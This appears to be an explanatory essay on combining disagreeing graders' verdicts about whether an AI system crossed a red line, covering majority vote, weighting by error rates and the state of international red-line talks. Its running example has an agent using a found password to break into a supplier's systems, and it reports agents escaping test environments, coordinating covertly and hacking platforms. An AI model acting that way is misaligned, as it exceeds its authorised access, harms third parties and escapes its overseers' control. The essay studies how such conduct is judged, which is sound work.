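# Aggregating disagreeing graders and settling split judgments of AI harm

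## What a split judgment is and why a red line forces a yes or no

When an AI system may have caused harm, companies, regulators and researchers often ask several graders to judge what it did, because any one grader can err. A grader may be a person or another AI model. Graders often disagree about the same case, so a procedure called an aggregation rule has to combine their answers into one result. The choice of rule can decide whether a developer faces a penalty.

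In an invented case, a company sets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to test the company's network for weaknesses. Partway through, the agent finds a supplier's password, uses it to enter the supplier's computers and changes some settings. The supplier's ordering service goes down for nine hours. A rule forbids the company's AI systems from breaking into a third party's computers and causing serious damage. Seven graders read the agent's log. Four say the agent broke the rule and three say it did not.

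The panel of seven graders split four to three, which is as evenly as seven people can divide. In 12 of the 21 possible pairs of graders, the two gave opposite answers.

In July 2026 a swarm of agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Sensible graders might disagree about whether this second intrusion did "serious damage".

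There are four main positions on what to do with a 4 to 3 split, and they can lead to different results for the same actions by the agent. The first is to count the votes, in which case the agent crossed the line. The second is to weight graders by their estimated error rates, which could reverse that result if the three who said no have a much better record. The third is to send such a close split to adjudication, a further round in which experts examine the log and decide. The fourth is to keep the disagreement as information by recording a soft label, which here would show that four of the seven graders, or 57 percent, said yes.

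### Errors, rates and agreement

A finding is the panel's official conclusion that the agent crossed the red line. It is a false finding if the agent did not cross the line, and a missed breach occurs when the agent crossed it but the panel makes no finding. The two errors harm different people, usually to different degrees, which affects how many yes votes a finding should require (the quota). Both terms assume that there is a right answer about whether the agent crossed the line, which some defenders of the fourth position doubt for at least some cases.

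Individual graders make the same two kinds of error, so a single accuracy score describes them badly. A grader's sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the agent crossed the line, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of a yes when it did not. How far to trust a yes also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases in which the agent crossed the line.

Suppose one of the seven graders has read 100 logs, with a sensitivity of 80 percent, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a base rate of 10 percent. The grader says yes to 8 of the 10 logs with real breaches and to 9 of the 90 without. The grader is right about 89 of the 100 logs, but only 8 of the 17 yeses are correct. At a base rate of 50 percent, the same grader would give 45 yeses, of which 40 would be correct. The base rate depends partly on who chooses the logs. A regulator who opens a case only after a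 victim complains will probably see a higher base rate than one who samples logs at random.

Researchers usually report how well graders agree with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give. It equals 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Percentages can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two graders read 100 logs. Both say yes to 2, both say no to 92, and they split on the other 6, with each grader giving the only yes on three of them. They agree on 94 percent of the logs. But each says yes to only 5 logs, and two graders who answered yes at random at that rate would agree on 90.5 percent (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The coefficient divides their agreement beyond chance, 3.5 points, by the maximum possible, 9.5 points, which gives 0.37. (Alpha also includes a small correction for sample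 size, which does not change the result at two decimals.) If yes and no had been equally common, with 47 shared yeses and 47 shared noes, the same 94 percent would have given 0.88. The lower figure is the fairer description, since at least one grader saw a breach in 8 logs and they agreed on only 2 of those. Breaches of a red line ought to be rare, so a panel that reports 94 percent agreement may agree on little except the easy cases.

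A coefficient describes a whole batch of cases, and it can't settle any one of them or show why the graders disagreed. The 4 to 3 split could have any of three sources. First, a grader who said no may have made a mistake, such as missing the line of the log in which the agent uses the supplier's password. Second, the rule may be unclear. Nobody wrote down whether nine hours without orders counts as serious damage, so two careful readers may interpret it differently. Third, graders who accept the same facts and read the rule alike may still have different values, and disagree about how grave it is to cost a firm a day's income when nobody gets hurt. The last two sources can be hard to separate. If the drafters add a threshold of, say, six hours, the rule becomes clear, but the people who differed over values will now argue about the threshold. The vote count alone doesn't show which source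 caused a split, and there may well be several.

### How far states have come on red lines

In AI policy, a red line is a ban that allows no exceptions. The best-known attempt to get governments to agree on some is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its website defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include both things people do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and things the system itself does, such as copying itself without human authorisation.

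One example, which is close to the seven graders' case, would forbid the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A supplier's ordering service is hardly critical infrastructure, so the agent in the graders' case might well fall outside that ban, and a panel would first have to agree on what the ban covers. The organisers do not endorse any of their examples and leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

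The campaign launched on 22 September 2025, according to the OECD. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers thought 2026 might end with a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or with a joint statement by willing states launching talks on a binding treaty.

By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. The closest they came was on 22 September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. As Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain,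 France, Japan and India did not sign. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council a day later that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The United States and China have made narrower deals with each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

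Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for much longer, and they stalled too. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a week in Geneva that ended on 21 November with no binding rules and an agreement to talk for two more years. The convention under which those states meet decides by consensus, the equivalent of a unanimity quota on a panel, so any one country can block a result.

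Two days after Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That target falls almost a year after the campaign's deadline. States disagree even about the UN's role as a place to talk. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a draft that would affirm that role for non-military AI was approved by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

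States come closest to agreeing on broad principles. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Few governments would object to that in public, but a panel could not apply it to a log without much more detailed wording. The principle does not specify, for example, whether the company in the example lost control of its agent when the agent used the password, or only if somebody tried to stop it and failed. Guterres came closer to the practical problem when he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

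Bans and thresholds already exist below the level of a treaty. The *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* cites the European Union's AI Act, which bans a class of applications, and OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company must halt development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Somebody has to decide whether a given application or model crosses one of these lines.

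### Why a ban cannot stop at a fraction

Many people who use graders' answers never need a verdict. A team training a model to recognise break-ins can label the agent's log 0.57, and the model can learn that people disagree about logs like this one. A researcher can simply report the split as "four of seven". Neither has to do anything to the company or its agent.

A ban is different because people attach consequences to it. In the campaign's sketch of enforcement, national regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties for violations, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. Most of those steps involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a regulator withdraws a licence or whether states convene.

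Although a fine can be any amount, it should not be scaled to the share of graders who vote yes. Suppose the full fine is 10 million dollars and four of seven graders find that the agent crossed the line. A proportional fine of about 5.7 million would be wrong whatever happened. If the agent did not cross the line, the company pays 5.7 million for conduct that the rule allowed. If it did, the company gets a 43 percent discount because three graders were unpersuaded. The fine should depend on how serious the damage was, and the vote share doesn't measure that, since a panel can be unanimous about a minor breach and split over a possible catastrophe.

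Regulators can soften the yes-or-no choice considerably by attaching lighter measures to weaker evidence. For instance, they could order closer monitoring of the agent when four graders say yes and a shutdown only when six do. This seems sensible, but for each measure the regulator must still decide yes or no, based on whether enough graders said yes.

Unless the rule suspends the agent while a case is open, declining to answer has the same effect as answering no. If the seven graders split 4 to 3 and nobody resolves the split, the agent keeps running, just as it would if all seven had said no.

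## The case for majority vote

The simplest way to settle the seven graders' split is to count the votes, and anyone can check the result. A company that loses 4 to 3 needs only the seven answers to check it. To check a weighted count, it would also need the weights and the records behind them. Majority vote also needs no past data, which suits red lines, because a regulator with its first case has no record of how well the graders judged earlier ones. And since every grader counts equally, the company and its critics have no weights to argue about. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) uses majority vote to combine the answers of 11 AI models, for much the same reasons.

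### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority vote is the only rule for choosing between two answers that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which can be yes, no or a tie. It must treat the graders alike, so that any two of them can swap answers without changing the result (anonymity). It must also treat the answers alike, so that if every grader switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality). Finally, if the result is a tie or a yes and one grader moves towards yes, the new result must be yes, and likewise for no (positive responsiveness).

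The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of yes and no votes matter. Suppose three graders say yes, three say no and one abstains. If all six voters switched sides, the numbers would stay the same, so the result would too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that reversing leaves unchanged. If the abstainer then says yes, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a yes, and the result stays yes if more graders switch to yes.

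Anyone who prefers another rule therefore has to give up one of the conditions. For example, weighting graders unequally or letting an expert overrule them gives up anonymity. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people who build AI systems make collective decisions at many stages, including when graders' labels conflict, and should judge each procedure by the conditions it satisfies.

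Neutrality, the condition in May's theorem that both options be treated alike, may not suit judgments about a red line. There is an obvious reason to treat two candidates in an election alike. But when a panel judges whether a red line was breached, a false finding and a missed breach usually do different amounts of harm. If one is much worse, the panel could reasonably require more or fewer than four yes votes, and May's theorem is no argument against that.

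### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority vote would meet May's conditions even if all seven graders tossed coins, so those conditions don't show that a majority is likely to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet published an argument for that in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is right, and that each grader picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, a majority of an odd-sized panel is more likely to be right than a single grader, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the panel grows.

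If seven graders are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7 percent, since there are 35 ways to pick the four. The chances for exactly five, six and seven are 31.8, 24.7 and 8.2 percent. The majority is right in all of these cases, so it is right 87.4 percent of the time. Three such graders would give 78.4 percent and 21 would give 97.4 percent.

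Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that when graders are right more than half the time, adding two graders to an odd-sized panel makes the majority more likely to be right. The two new votes can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote. In that case, the result changes from wrong to right if both new graders are right, and from right to wrong if both are wrong. The first change is more likely because graders are right more often than not.

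*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models' labels with those of three human graders. The models agreed more with the human majority than with individual humans, by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha. This is what one would expect if voting cancels out individual mistakes, although people and models may also make the same mistakes.

If graders are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Seven graders who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 29 percent of the time, and with 21 graders the figure drops to 17 percent. Even good graders can be wrong more often than not on particular kinds of case. If only one easily missed line of the log shows the agent using the password, most graders may miss it, and a larger panel will make the wrong answer look better supported.

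In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on a job much like the seven graders'. Each model read another AI system's output, such as a coding agent's log, and decided whether it met one written requirement. On the coding logs, the best model scored 89.4 percent (the average of its accuracy when the right answer was yes and when it was no), human graders scored 90.5 percent and the weakest model scored 61.7 percent. A majority of several votes generally did better than one vote, though each added vote helped less. But on items where a single vote was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to zero with nine. The researchers removed requirements that were too vague to check, so graders who must decide what "serious damage" means may well do worse than these scores suggest.

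### When majority is the best possible rule

Condorcet showed that a majority can beat one grader. Shteingart and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no other rule beats the majority. If the odds that the agent crossed the line start out even and each grader is right with probability p, each yes multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each no divides them by the same amount. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the size of the lead matters, and a breach is the more likely answer exactly when the yeses outnumber the noes. If both errors are equally bad, the panel does best by choosing the more likely answer, which means following the majority.

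The proof also implies that a 4 to 3 majority is no more reliable than a single grader. With p at 70 percent, the odds that such a majority is right are 7 to 3, or 70 percent. A 5 to 2 majority is right 93 percent of the time and a unanimous panel 99.7 percent, but about a third of cases would split 4 to 3. The figure of 87.4 percent is an average over all splits.

An audit in *SynthAVE* (2026) also suggests that errors cluster where graders disagree. A panel of 21 AI graders checked labels for products in online catalogues. Human auditors overturned 12 of 400 majority labels, but none of the 100 unanimous ones they examined. But the auditors worked on the project, and a product's attributes are probably easier to judge than how serious damage is.

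The proof that majority is the best rule rests on five premises:

- The question has a right answer.
- The graders err independently. Graders who share a blind spot carry less information than their number suggests.
- They are equally good, right more than half the time, and as reliable when the agent crossed the line as when it did not.
- A breach and no breach are equally likely before anyone votes.
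- A false finding and a missed breach cost the same.

Majority vote can remain the best rule when some of these conditions fail. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out how far the base rate can be from one half before that stops being true. If all graders have the same error rate for both answers, the base rate must lie between that error rate and one minus it. For graders who err 30 percent of the time, the range is 30 to 70 percent. Breaches of a red line should be rarer than that. If the base rate is 10 percent, the odds of a breach start at 1 to 9, and a 4 to 3 vote for a breach raises them only to 7 to 27, so the agent would have crossed the line in about 21 percent of such cases.

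Majority vote does much better when graders seldom raise false alarms. Purificato and colleagues also cover graders whose two error rates differ. Suppose all seven graders have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Each yes multiplies the odds of a breach by 8 (0.8/0.1), and each no divides them by 4.5 (0.9/0.2). Four yeses and three noes multiply the odds by about 45, so at a base rate of 10 percent, a 4 to 3 finding of a breach is correct 83 percent of the time. For this panel, majority vote is the best rule at any base rate from about 2 to 44 percent. When breaches are rare, the case for majority vote therefore depends heavily on how often graders flag logs that contain no breach.

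### How widely researchers use it

Majority vote is the most common rule among researchers who say which one they used. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those with labels to combine, 34 percent used majority vote, 14 percent had a skilled person settle the labels and 1 percent used a statistical model. Another 46 percent did not clearly explain their method. One team reported getting better results from majority vote than from a statistical model.

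*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, based on details that an AI model extracted from 1,603 papers. For 2022 to 2025, 12 percent of grading tasks used majority vote and 75.6 percent described no method. The count includes tasks such as writing text, where there may be nothing to vote on, so the second figure is weaker evidence of poor reporting than it seems. Of the 464 tasks that named a method, 49 percent used majority vote, down from 62 percent in 2018 to 2021. The share that relied on discussion until graders agreed rose from 13 to 23 percent between the two periods.

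Labeling hate speech is closer to judging AI harm. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) found in *Web(er) of Hate* that, of 135 hate-speech datasets, 48 relied on a simple majority, 27 on additional graders and 8 on meetings, while 9 left out the disputed cases, which a panel judging a possible breach cannot do.

The popularity of majority vote is weak evidence that it suits decisions about a red line. A researcher with thousands of labels can tolerate some wrong ones, but a company that loses a 4 to 3 vote is affected only by the label in its own case. Some researchers also object to majority vote in general. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that it silences minority views.

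### How it compares with more complex rules

De-Marcos and colleagues argue that majority vote outperforms complex statistical models when a panel has 10 to 20 fairly good graders, because the models then overfit to noise. They cite earlier studies, including a 2018 study by Paun and colleagues. Klie and colleagues cite the same 2018 study as evidence that complex methods can produce better labels, although they too call majority vote a strong baseline.

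In their 2026 test, de-Marcos and colleagues compared the majority vote with the individual models on the panel. The majority vote never beat the best model, but it ranked among the top four of twelve on all four datasets. On film reviews, for example, it scored 0.952 against the best model's 0.961, where 1 is perfect. This result is useful for anyone who does not know in advance which grader is best.

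*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) directly compared majority vote with other rules, using nine AI graders and four datasets. Majority vote was right 72.0, 77.7, 88.7 and 92.7 percent of the time. Weighting the graders by accuracy improved on this by at most 0.2 points. The Dawid-Skene method, a latent-truth model, ranged from 1.3 points worse than majority vote to 0.8 points better. However, these graders tended to make the same mistakes, which leaves little independent information for any rule to combine.

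The gap between majority and weighted voting can be much larger when graders are independent but differ in quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports a simulation with six such graders in which majority vote was 59.7 percent accurate and a weighted vote was 72.6 percent accurate. Weighting added little when all six graders were good and much alike. Majority vote therefore seems a sensible default when graders are similar, but a poor one when a panel mixes experts with people who are nearly guessing.

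### Ties, abstentions and very small panels

Seven graders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains. Suppose one of the four who said yes turns out to own shares in the supplier and withdraws, leaving the panel split 3 to 3. May's theorem allows a tie as an outcome, but the regulator still has to decide what happens to the agent.

De-Marcos and colleagues broke ties by choosing the label that came first in the alphabet. This hardly mattered, because only 0.44 percent of their cases were tied. Applied to a yes-or-no question about harm, however, the rule would always clear the agent, because "no" comes before "yes". Wang and colleagues mention a dataset whose makers resolved ties in favour of the positive label. Both methods violate neutrality, and giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity. Adding a grader preserves both if the new grader's vote counts the same as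 the others. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 8 percent of publications reported using additional workers or experts to break ties.

It is better to start with an odd number of graders. If five graders are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7 percent of the time. Adding a sixth equally accurate grader, with ties settled by a coin toss, leaves that figure unchanged.

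Abstentions also make "majority" ambiguous. If three graders say yes, two say no and two abstain, yes has most of the votes cast but not most of the panel. May's version of the rule compares only the votes cast. A regulator who requires four yes votes out of seven in effect counts each abstention as a no, and should say so before the graders vote.

On a very small panel, the result depends heavily on who happens to serve. If the regulator had appointed only three of the seven graders, the majority would have said yes in 22 of the 35 possible trios and no in the other 13. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proves more generally that when a label rests on a single vote, a different draw of graders can flip it, which can change rankings of AI systems based on such labels.

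Two panels are more likely to reach opposite results when the pool of possible graders is more evenly divided. The figures below assume a large pool and independent draws.

| Share of the pool that would say yes | Two panels of three disagree | Two panels of seven disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 41% |
| 70% | 34% | 22% |
| 80% | 19% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

In a dataset by Haber and colleagues, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite as an example of thorough reporting, three trained graders decided whether each of 15,000 online comments contained an attack. They were unanimous on 49.4 percent of the comments, and a single vote decided the rest. If three new graders from the same pool had judged each comment, between 21 and 34 percent of the majority labels would have changed. The figure would be 21 percent if all the comments were equally divisive, and 34 percent if some split the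 pool in half and the rest caused no disagreement.

Relying on one grader is risky too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) revisited 225 items that each had a single label for whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence. It collected five new answers per item, and the majority matched the original label for only 74 percent of the items.

AI graders may also change their own answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI graders repeatedly judged which of two responses was better, and about 14 percent of their verdicts changed on a rerun. If seven AI graders each reversed themselves independently at that rate, a rerun would overturn a 4 to 3 result about 32 percent of the time. But reruns are cheap, so a regulator who uses AI graders could run the panel several times and see whether the majority holds.

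## The case for weighting graders by their error rates

Majority vote works best when graders are about equally reliable, and the seven in the example may not be. Suppose the four who said yes are lenient and the three who said no are strict. The lenient graders say yes to 90 percent of the logs in which an agent committed a breach, but also to 40 percent of the logs in which it did not. The strict graders say yes to only 80 percent of the logs with a breach, but to just 5 percent of those without one.

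A yes from a lenient grader is weak evidence, because lenient graders often say yes when there was no breach. It multiplies the odds of a breach by 2.25 (0.9/0.4). A no from a strict grader multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.2/0.95). Together, the four lenient yeses and three strict noes multiply the odds by 2.25⁴ × 0.2105³, or about 0.24. If the odds start out even, the probability of a breach is about 19 percent, so the three noes outweigh the four yeses. At a base rate of 10 percent, the probability is below 3 percent.

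This is still a vote, but one with unequal weights. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, show that each yes adds ln(s/(1 − s)) + ln((1 − f)/f) points to the log odds, where s is the grader's sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. A yes from a lenient grader is worth 2.6 points, and one from a strict grader is worth 4.3. Starting from even odds, a finding needs more than 11.8 of the 23.4 points available, so four lenient yeses, which total 10.4, are not enough.

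If the two groups had given the opposite answers, the three yes votes from the strict graders would have been worth 13.0 points. The regulator would then have made a finding on a minority of the votes, with a 76 percent probability of being right. A base rate of 10 percent would have raised the requirement to 14.0 points and prevented that finding.

A grader's weight depends on how much their answers reveal about the case, which can differ from how often they are right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a grader who chooses the same answer 90 percent of the time whatever the truth is. That grader's weight is zero. A grader biased towards one answer can have low accuracy and still be informative, because the calculation corrects for the bias. Even a grader who is always wrong would be as useful as one who is always right, if the regulator knew they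 were always wrong.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

To calculate these weights directly, a regulator needs logs for which it already knows the right answers, and it may not have any. Medicine has a similar problem when several doctors take a patient's history and record conflicting answers, with no way to check who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the pattern of agreement across many patients. A doctor who often disagrees with colleagues who otherwise agree with each other is probably making more mistakes than they are.

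R Documentation's *anesthesia {rater}* describes the data they used. Five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery, working from a standard form. One rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

The Dawid-Skene model makes three assumptions. First, every case has one true answer, which nobody observes. Second, every grader has a fixed table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer the grader could give for each possible true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate determine the whole table. Third, graders err independently given the true answer, so one grader's mistake on a case doesn't make another grader more likely to get it wrong.

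Under these assumptions it is possible to write down how probable any set of answers is. For log i, let aᵢ be the probability of the graders' answers if the agent crossed the line. It is the product of s for every grader who said yes and 1 − s for every grader who said no. Let bᵢ be the probability of the same answers if the agent did not cross the line, which is the same product with f in place of s. If π is the base rate, the probability of all the answers to N logs, called the likelihood, is

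L = [πa₁ + (1 − π)b₁] × [πa₂ + (1 − π)b₂] × … × [πa_N + (1 − π)b_N]

The best estimates of the error rates and the base rate are the ones that maximise L. The regulator can't count each grader's errors without the true answers, or work out the probable answers without the error rates, and it has neither. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm therefore starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

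In the E-step, it takes the current error rates as correct and calculates μᵢ, the probability that log i contains a breach:

μᵢ = πaᵢ / [πaᵢ + (1 − π)bᵢ]

In the M-step, it takes these probabilities as correct and recalculates the rates. A log with a μ of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a breach and three tenths of a clean log:

- A grader's sensitivity is the sum of μ over the logs to which the grader said yes, divided by the sum of μ over all the logs the grader read.
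- The false-alarm rate is the same fraction with 1 − μ in place of μ.
- The base rate is the average of μ over all logs.

Raykar and colleagues start by setting μ to the share of graders who said yes. No round can lower the likelihood, so the estimates converge. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", though it may converge to a local maximum rather than the best solution overall.

### Two rounds on twenty logs

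Suppose three graders, A, B and C, each judge whether the same 20 logs show a breach. All three said yes to 6 logs and no to 5. B alone said yes to 4 others, and C alone to another 4. On the last log, B and C said yes and A said no, so it would be judged a breach by majority vote.

The starting values of μ are 1 for the 6 unanimous yeses, 2/3 for the log that only B and C flagged, 1/3 for the 8 logs with a single yes, and 0 for the rest. They add up to 9.33 expected breaches, a base rate of 47 percent. Grader A said yes only to the 6 unanimous logs, which gives a sensitivity of 6/9.33, or 64 percent, and a false-alarm rate of zero. B's yeses cover 6 + 2/3 + 4/3 = 8 expected breaches, a sensitivity of 86 percent. They also cover 3 of the 10.67 expected clean logs, a false-alarm rate of 28 percent. C's rates are the same.

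The E-step then uses these rates to compute new probabilities. For the log that B and C flagged, the calculation gives 0.467 × 0.357 × 0.857² = 0.122 for a breach and 0.533 × 1 × 0.281² = 0.042 for no breach. The new μ is 0.122/(0.122 + 0.042), or 74 percent. For logs with a single yes, μ falls to 16 percent, because B and C now look prone to false alarms.

In the second round the expected number of breaches drops to 8.1. A's sensitivity rises to 74 percent, because most of the logs A had missed no longer look like breaches. B and C now have a sensitivity of 91 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. As a result, the disputed log's probability reverses direction and falls to 61 percent.

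| Who said yes | Logs | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | 1 | 67% | 74% | 61% | 0% |
| B alone or C alone | 8 | 33% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| Nobody | 5 | 0% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |

The estimated probability that the disputed log is a breach falls to 44 percent in the third round and 26 percent in the fourth, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. By then the algorithm estimates that A makes no errors, while B and C catch every breach but also flag 36 percent of clean logs. It has overruled a 2 to 1 majority without an answer key. There is reasonable evidence for doing so, since B and C each flagged four logs that no other grader flagged.

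But a probability of zero is much too confident an estimate from 20 logs. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper, and that these are rarely plausible. They prefer Bayesian versions of the model, which start with a mild prior belief about the graders and average over all the error rates that fit the data.

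Even a crude prior changes the estimate. If each of the graders' rates starts with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, the same 20 logs give the disputed log about a 40 percent probability of being a breach. That is still too low to call it a breach if a false alarm is as bad as a missed breach, but a regulator would treat 40 percent very differently from zero.

When Pullin and colleagues refitted the anaesthetists' data using Bayesian methods, the ratings of 40 of the 45 patients were still almost certain. One of the other five had a 40 percent probability of belonging in the healthiest category and a 60 percent probability of belonging in the next.

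### What the model needs

The model generally needs at least three graders. Two graders can produce only four patterns of answers to a log (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and because the shares of the four patterns add up to 100 percent, only three of them are independent. With two graders, the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two false-alarm rates and a base rate. Three graders give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. Seven graders give 127 for 15 unknowns, which is more than enough if there are enough logs to measure how often each pattern occurs.

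Even with enough numbers, there may be more than one solution. Dawid and Skene did not prove that their algorithm finds the right error rates. Researchers first worked out when the right rates can be found for special cases such as yes-or-no labels, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021).

No number of answers can distinguish a solution from its mirror image, in which every breach is relabeled as a clean log and every clean log as a breach, because the two have exactly the same likelihood. In the mirror image of the 4 to 3 example, the lenient graders have a sensitivity of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 90 percent, the strict graders have a sensitivity of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 80 percent, and the probability of a breach is 81 percent instead of 19.

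Researchers resolve this by assuming that graders generally do better than chance. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) builds the assumption into the model by requiring every grader's sensitivity to exceed their false-alarm rate. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (Camilleri and Williams, 2020) instead starts the algorithm from error tables in which nearly every answer is right. On records of mouse behaviour, this gave better results than the best of 30 random starts.

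Starting from the majority's answers has a similar effect, so the model depends more on majority vote than it appears to. It can overrule the majority on particular logs, but only by assuming that the majority is usually right. If most graders misread a class of logs, such as those in which an agent uses a password it happened to find, the model will probably assign higher error rates to the few who read them correctly.

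The graders must also have read many of the same logs. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) estimates error rates from how often each pair of graders gives each combination of answers. Halving the error in one of those frequencies takes about four times as many shared logs. Nobody has to read every log, however. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning work so that every pair of graders shares some logs. If one grader is very good, everyone else has then been compared with that person, even though the organisers don't know who it is.

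Ibrahim and Fu show that when two graders have no logs in common, two designated graders can fill the gap by reading some of each one's logs. A regulator with a changing pool of experts could do this with fairly little extra work by having two permanent members read a sample of everyone's cases.

### How much weighting gains, and the main extensions

Raykar and colleagues tested their version on breast scans, where a biopsy can establish whether a growth is cancerous. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random cancer above a random harmless growth, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With two simulated experts and three simulated novices, their model scored 0.991 and majority vote scored 0.962. With one expert and seven novices, the gap grew to 0.967 against 0.872. With four real radiologists judging 75 growths, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.944 and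 0.937.

The simulated radiologists made their errors in exactly the way the model assumes, so the first two results show what weighting can do under ideal conditions. The third is closer to a real panel, but with 75 growths, a difference this small could easily be luck.

The comparison also makes weighting look better than it is for another reason. The method of Raykar and colleagues learns the error rates together with a classifier that uses measurements of each scan, such as the shape of the growth. The classifier's prediction replaces the base rate as the starting point for each case. For AI agents, the equivalent measurements would be features of the log, like the number of failed logins or the hours of downtime. This could help a regulator with thousands of logs, but in a single contested case, the finding would depend partly on how much the log resembles other agents' logs, which the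 company could fairly call irrelevant to what its own agent did.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the plain model to labels from a large crowd, with up to 25 people labelling the meaning of a word in each sentence. The model assigned most labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained graders had agreed poorly, and the work cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But because the model calculated that certainty, it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

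Researchers have since relaxed most of those assumptions. The plain model gives a grader the same error rates on easy and hard cases. Raykar and colleagues concede that this is "not entirely true" of radiologists, some of whom are better at finding particular kinds of tumour. Han and colleagues add a difficulty level for each case, and greater difficulty lowers every grader's chance of being right.

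They tested this on five dentists who looked for tooth decay in X-rays and on nearly 200 online workers who judged whether one sentence implies another. In both sets, the plain model predicted more closely divided votes than the graders cast. Versions that included case difficulty came closer to the real distribution. This matters quite a lot for a 4 to 3 split. If the log is simply hard to judge, every grader's answer deserves less weight, including the strict graders', and the result should move back towards the base rate. However, these versions have more unknowns, and Ibrahim and Fu note that it is unclear when the data are enough to estimate them.

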